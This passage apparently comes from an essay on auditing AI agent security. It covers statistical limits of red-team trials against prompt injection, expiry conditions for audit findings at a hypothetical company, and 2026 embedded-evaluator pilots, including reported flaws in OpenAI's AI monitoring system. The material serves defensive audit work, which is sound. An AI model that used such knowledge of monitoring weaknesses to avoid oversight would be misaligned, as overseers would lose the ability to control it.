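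The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, and variations on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the auditor has only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

A bigger problem is that p describes only the attacks the auditor chose. Write s(a) for the chance that attack a succeeds. The auditor's trials estimate the average of s(a) over some collection of attacks, while an attacker who adapts looks for the one with the highest s(a). If one wording in 10,000 works every time, 300 random attempts have a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can succeed on every later attempt. The 3/n bound is still correct for the auditor's collection, but it doesn't limit that attacker's success rate.

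The auditor could instead count each team of skilled attackers as one trial. If three independent teams each spend a month on the agent and fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 63% on a fourth similar team's chance of success. Few companies could pay for enough teams to lower that bound much. This is a good reason to begin with the script that always obeys the attacker, because testing a restriction against the script doesn't require anyone to guess the words that would persuade the agent.

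### Writing the expiry into the finding

A finding should state the conditions it depends on, so that readers can tell when it has expired. "Fernhill's agent is secure against prompt injection" doesn't state any. A better version would be "In March, using version 4.2 with a $2,000 limit, a script that obeyed every planted instruction could not pay an account outside the approved list, which only two named employees can edit." This finding needs another look if Fernhill changes the version, the limit or the people who control the list.

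Brundage and colleagues want certificates to work this way, with an automatic downgrade when an important assumption fails. They point to aviation, where an organisation has to seek a change to its certificate when it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies update their systems far more often than airlines do, and nobody has agreed which changes should reopen an audit. Fernhill would never have a valid audit if every edited prompt reopened it, but a rule that counted only new models would miss the relaxed filter.

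A practical compromise is to rerun the relevant automated tests after every change and call the auditor back only if the results get worse or the change is on the list of triggers. Some parts of the audit need other schedules. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance and general security once or twice a year, adding reviews after events such as training runs, releases and incidents, and monitoring configuration and API behaviour continuously.

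A finding can also go out of date because attackers improve. Suppose the auditor expects a defence to hold until attackers' models can reliably do tasks four times as long as they can today. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, task length would double twice in about nine months. The finding should expire after nine months even if Fernhill changes nothing, and sooner if somebody releases an open-weight model that can do those tasks.

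Someone at Fernhill therefore has to keep up with new attacks. Each month, that person could read government advisories, incident reports, changes to the ATLAS catalogue and notices from the model's developer, and ask whether any of Fernhill's attackers could carry out the reported attacks with the access they have. Fernhill adds a test for each attack that they could carry out, and records why it ruled out the others. After the July reports about replayed reasoning blocks, a company that sends such blocks to customers should have added a test that replays them across accounts. Fernhill doesn't send any, so it would only need to record that in the log.

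Public reports can arrive late. OpenAI's account of the July extraction campaign came out nearly three months after the campaign began. Private channels could be faster. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second among AI security priorities, behind a national deterrence strategy. A small company may not get into those channels, so its contracts should require suppliers to pass on relevant warnings.

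Fernhill can also use its own monitoring to correct the threat model. The 40% chance of a successful injection was a guess, but after six months of recording blocked payments, the company will know much more about how often people try. If attempts rise sharply, Fernhill should revisit the ranking, even if none has succeeded.

### What evaluators were allowed to examine in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators watching models in training, following decisions about them and speaking directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

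OpenAI's terms were narrower than that promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff would have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They could read the models' raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents. Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access.

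Apollo Research got more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, and chooses which employees the team may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

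Access had been even tighter in the summer. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people. In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to code, documents and the knowledge of some technical staff, but were escorted and used OpenAI's devices. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the researchers haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the broad summary released to the public couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

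METR's work at Anthropic went deeper. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

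METR could still publicly disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer without access to private data would have had a much weaker basis for saying so.

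Most of this work concerned whether models behave as intended or how much AI is speeding up research. None of the four assessments that OpenAI announced in November aimed to test whether an outsider could steal the weights, poison the training data or copy a model through its API. The summer pilot comes closest, because an agent that can avoid monitoring is dangerous whether it went wrong by itself or an attacker hijacked it. Accenture's work at Anthropic includes testing safeguards, which should cover some jailbreaks. But these assessments are not a substitute for security audits for a customer who wants to know how well either company resists attack.

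### Objections to auditing this way

A wide audit can still leave time for depth if the auditor divides the days unequally. If Fernhill can pay for 60 days of work, an equal split gives each of the five attack families 12, which is hardly enough to build a serious adaptive attack. The auditor could instead spend two days on each family looking for obvious failures, then 35 on injection and 15 on the weights, and move time if the first check finds something unexpected. The other three families still get only a shallow check, and the auditor has to say so in the report.

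The 2026 terms support a second objection, that companies control what auditors see. Disclosure helps a little, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo says it can, however, report a refusal to confirm. Brundage and colleagues would go further by having auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. That seems right, but the threat is credible only if the auditor can afford to lose the client.

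Payment is therefore part of the same problem. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace this. The same day, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, so Accenture probably doesn't meet that condition. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce is working without payment, which avoids one conflict of interest but would be hard to sustain for years.

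Auditors who work alongside employees may also come to like them. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that it is hard to criticise people after Friday drinks with them. But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, in which case keeping them away from staff would make the audit worse. It seems better to rotate the auditors and make them wait before taking a job at the company.

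A third objection is that any table like Fernhill's will turn into a checklist, particularly if the tests stay the same every year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and keep some loosely structured red-team work for problems that nobody has listed. Fernhill's auditor could set aside a fifth of the budget for this. If the auditor keeps finding more problems this way than with the listed tests, the list is out of date.

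An auditor's access also gives attackers more to steal. A criminal who breaks into the auditor's laptop might find working credentials, the results of every successful attack and the location of the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Companies in other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, minimal permissions, logs of everything a visitor opens and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments that protect the company's model and the auditor's tests from each other, though developers had tried these only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Whatever Fernhill can afford, it should add the auditor's accounts and reports to its own list of assets, and check that the accounts stop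 working the day the audit ends.
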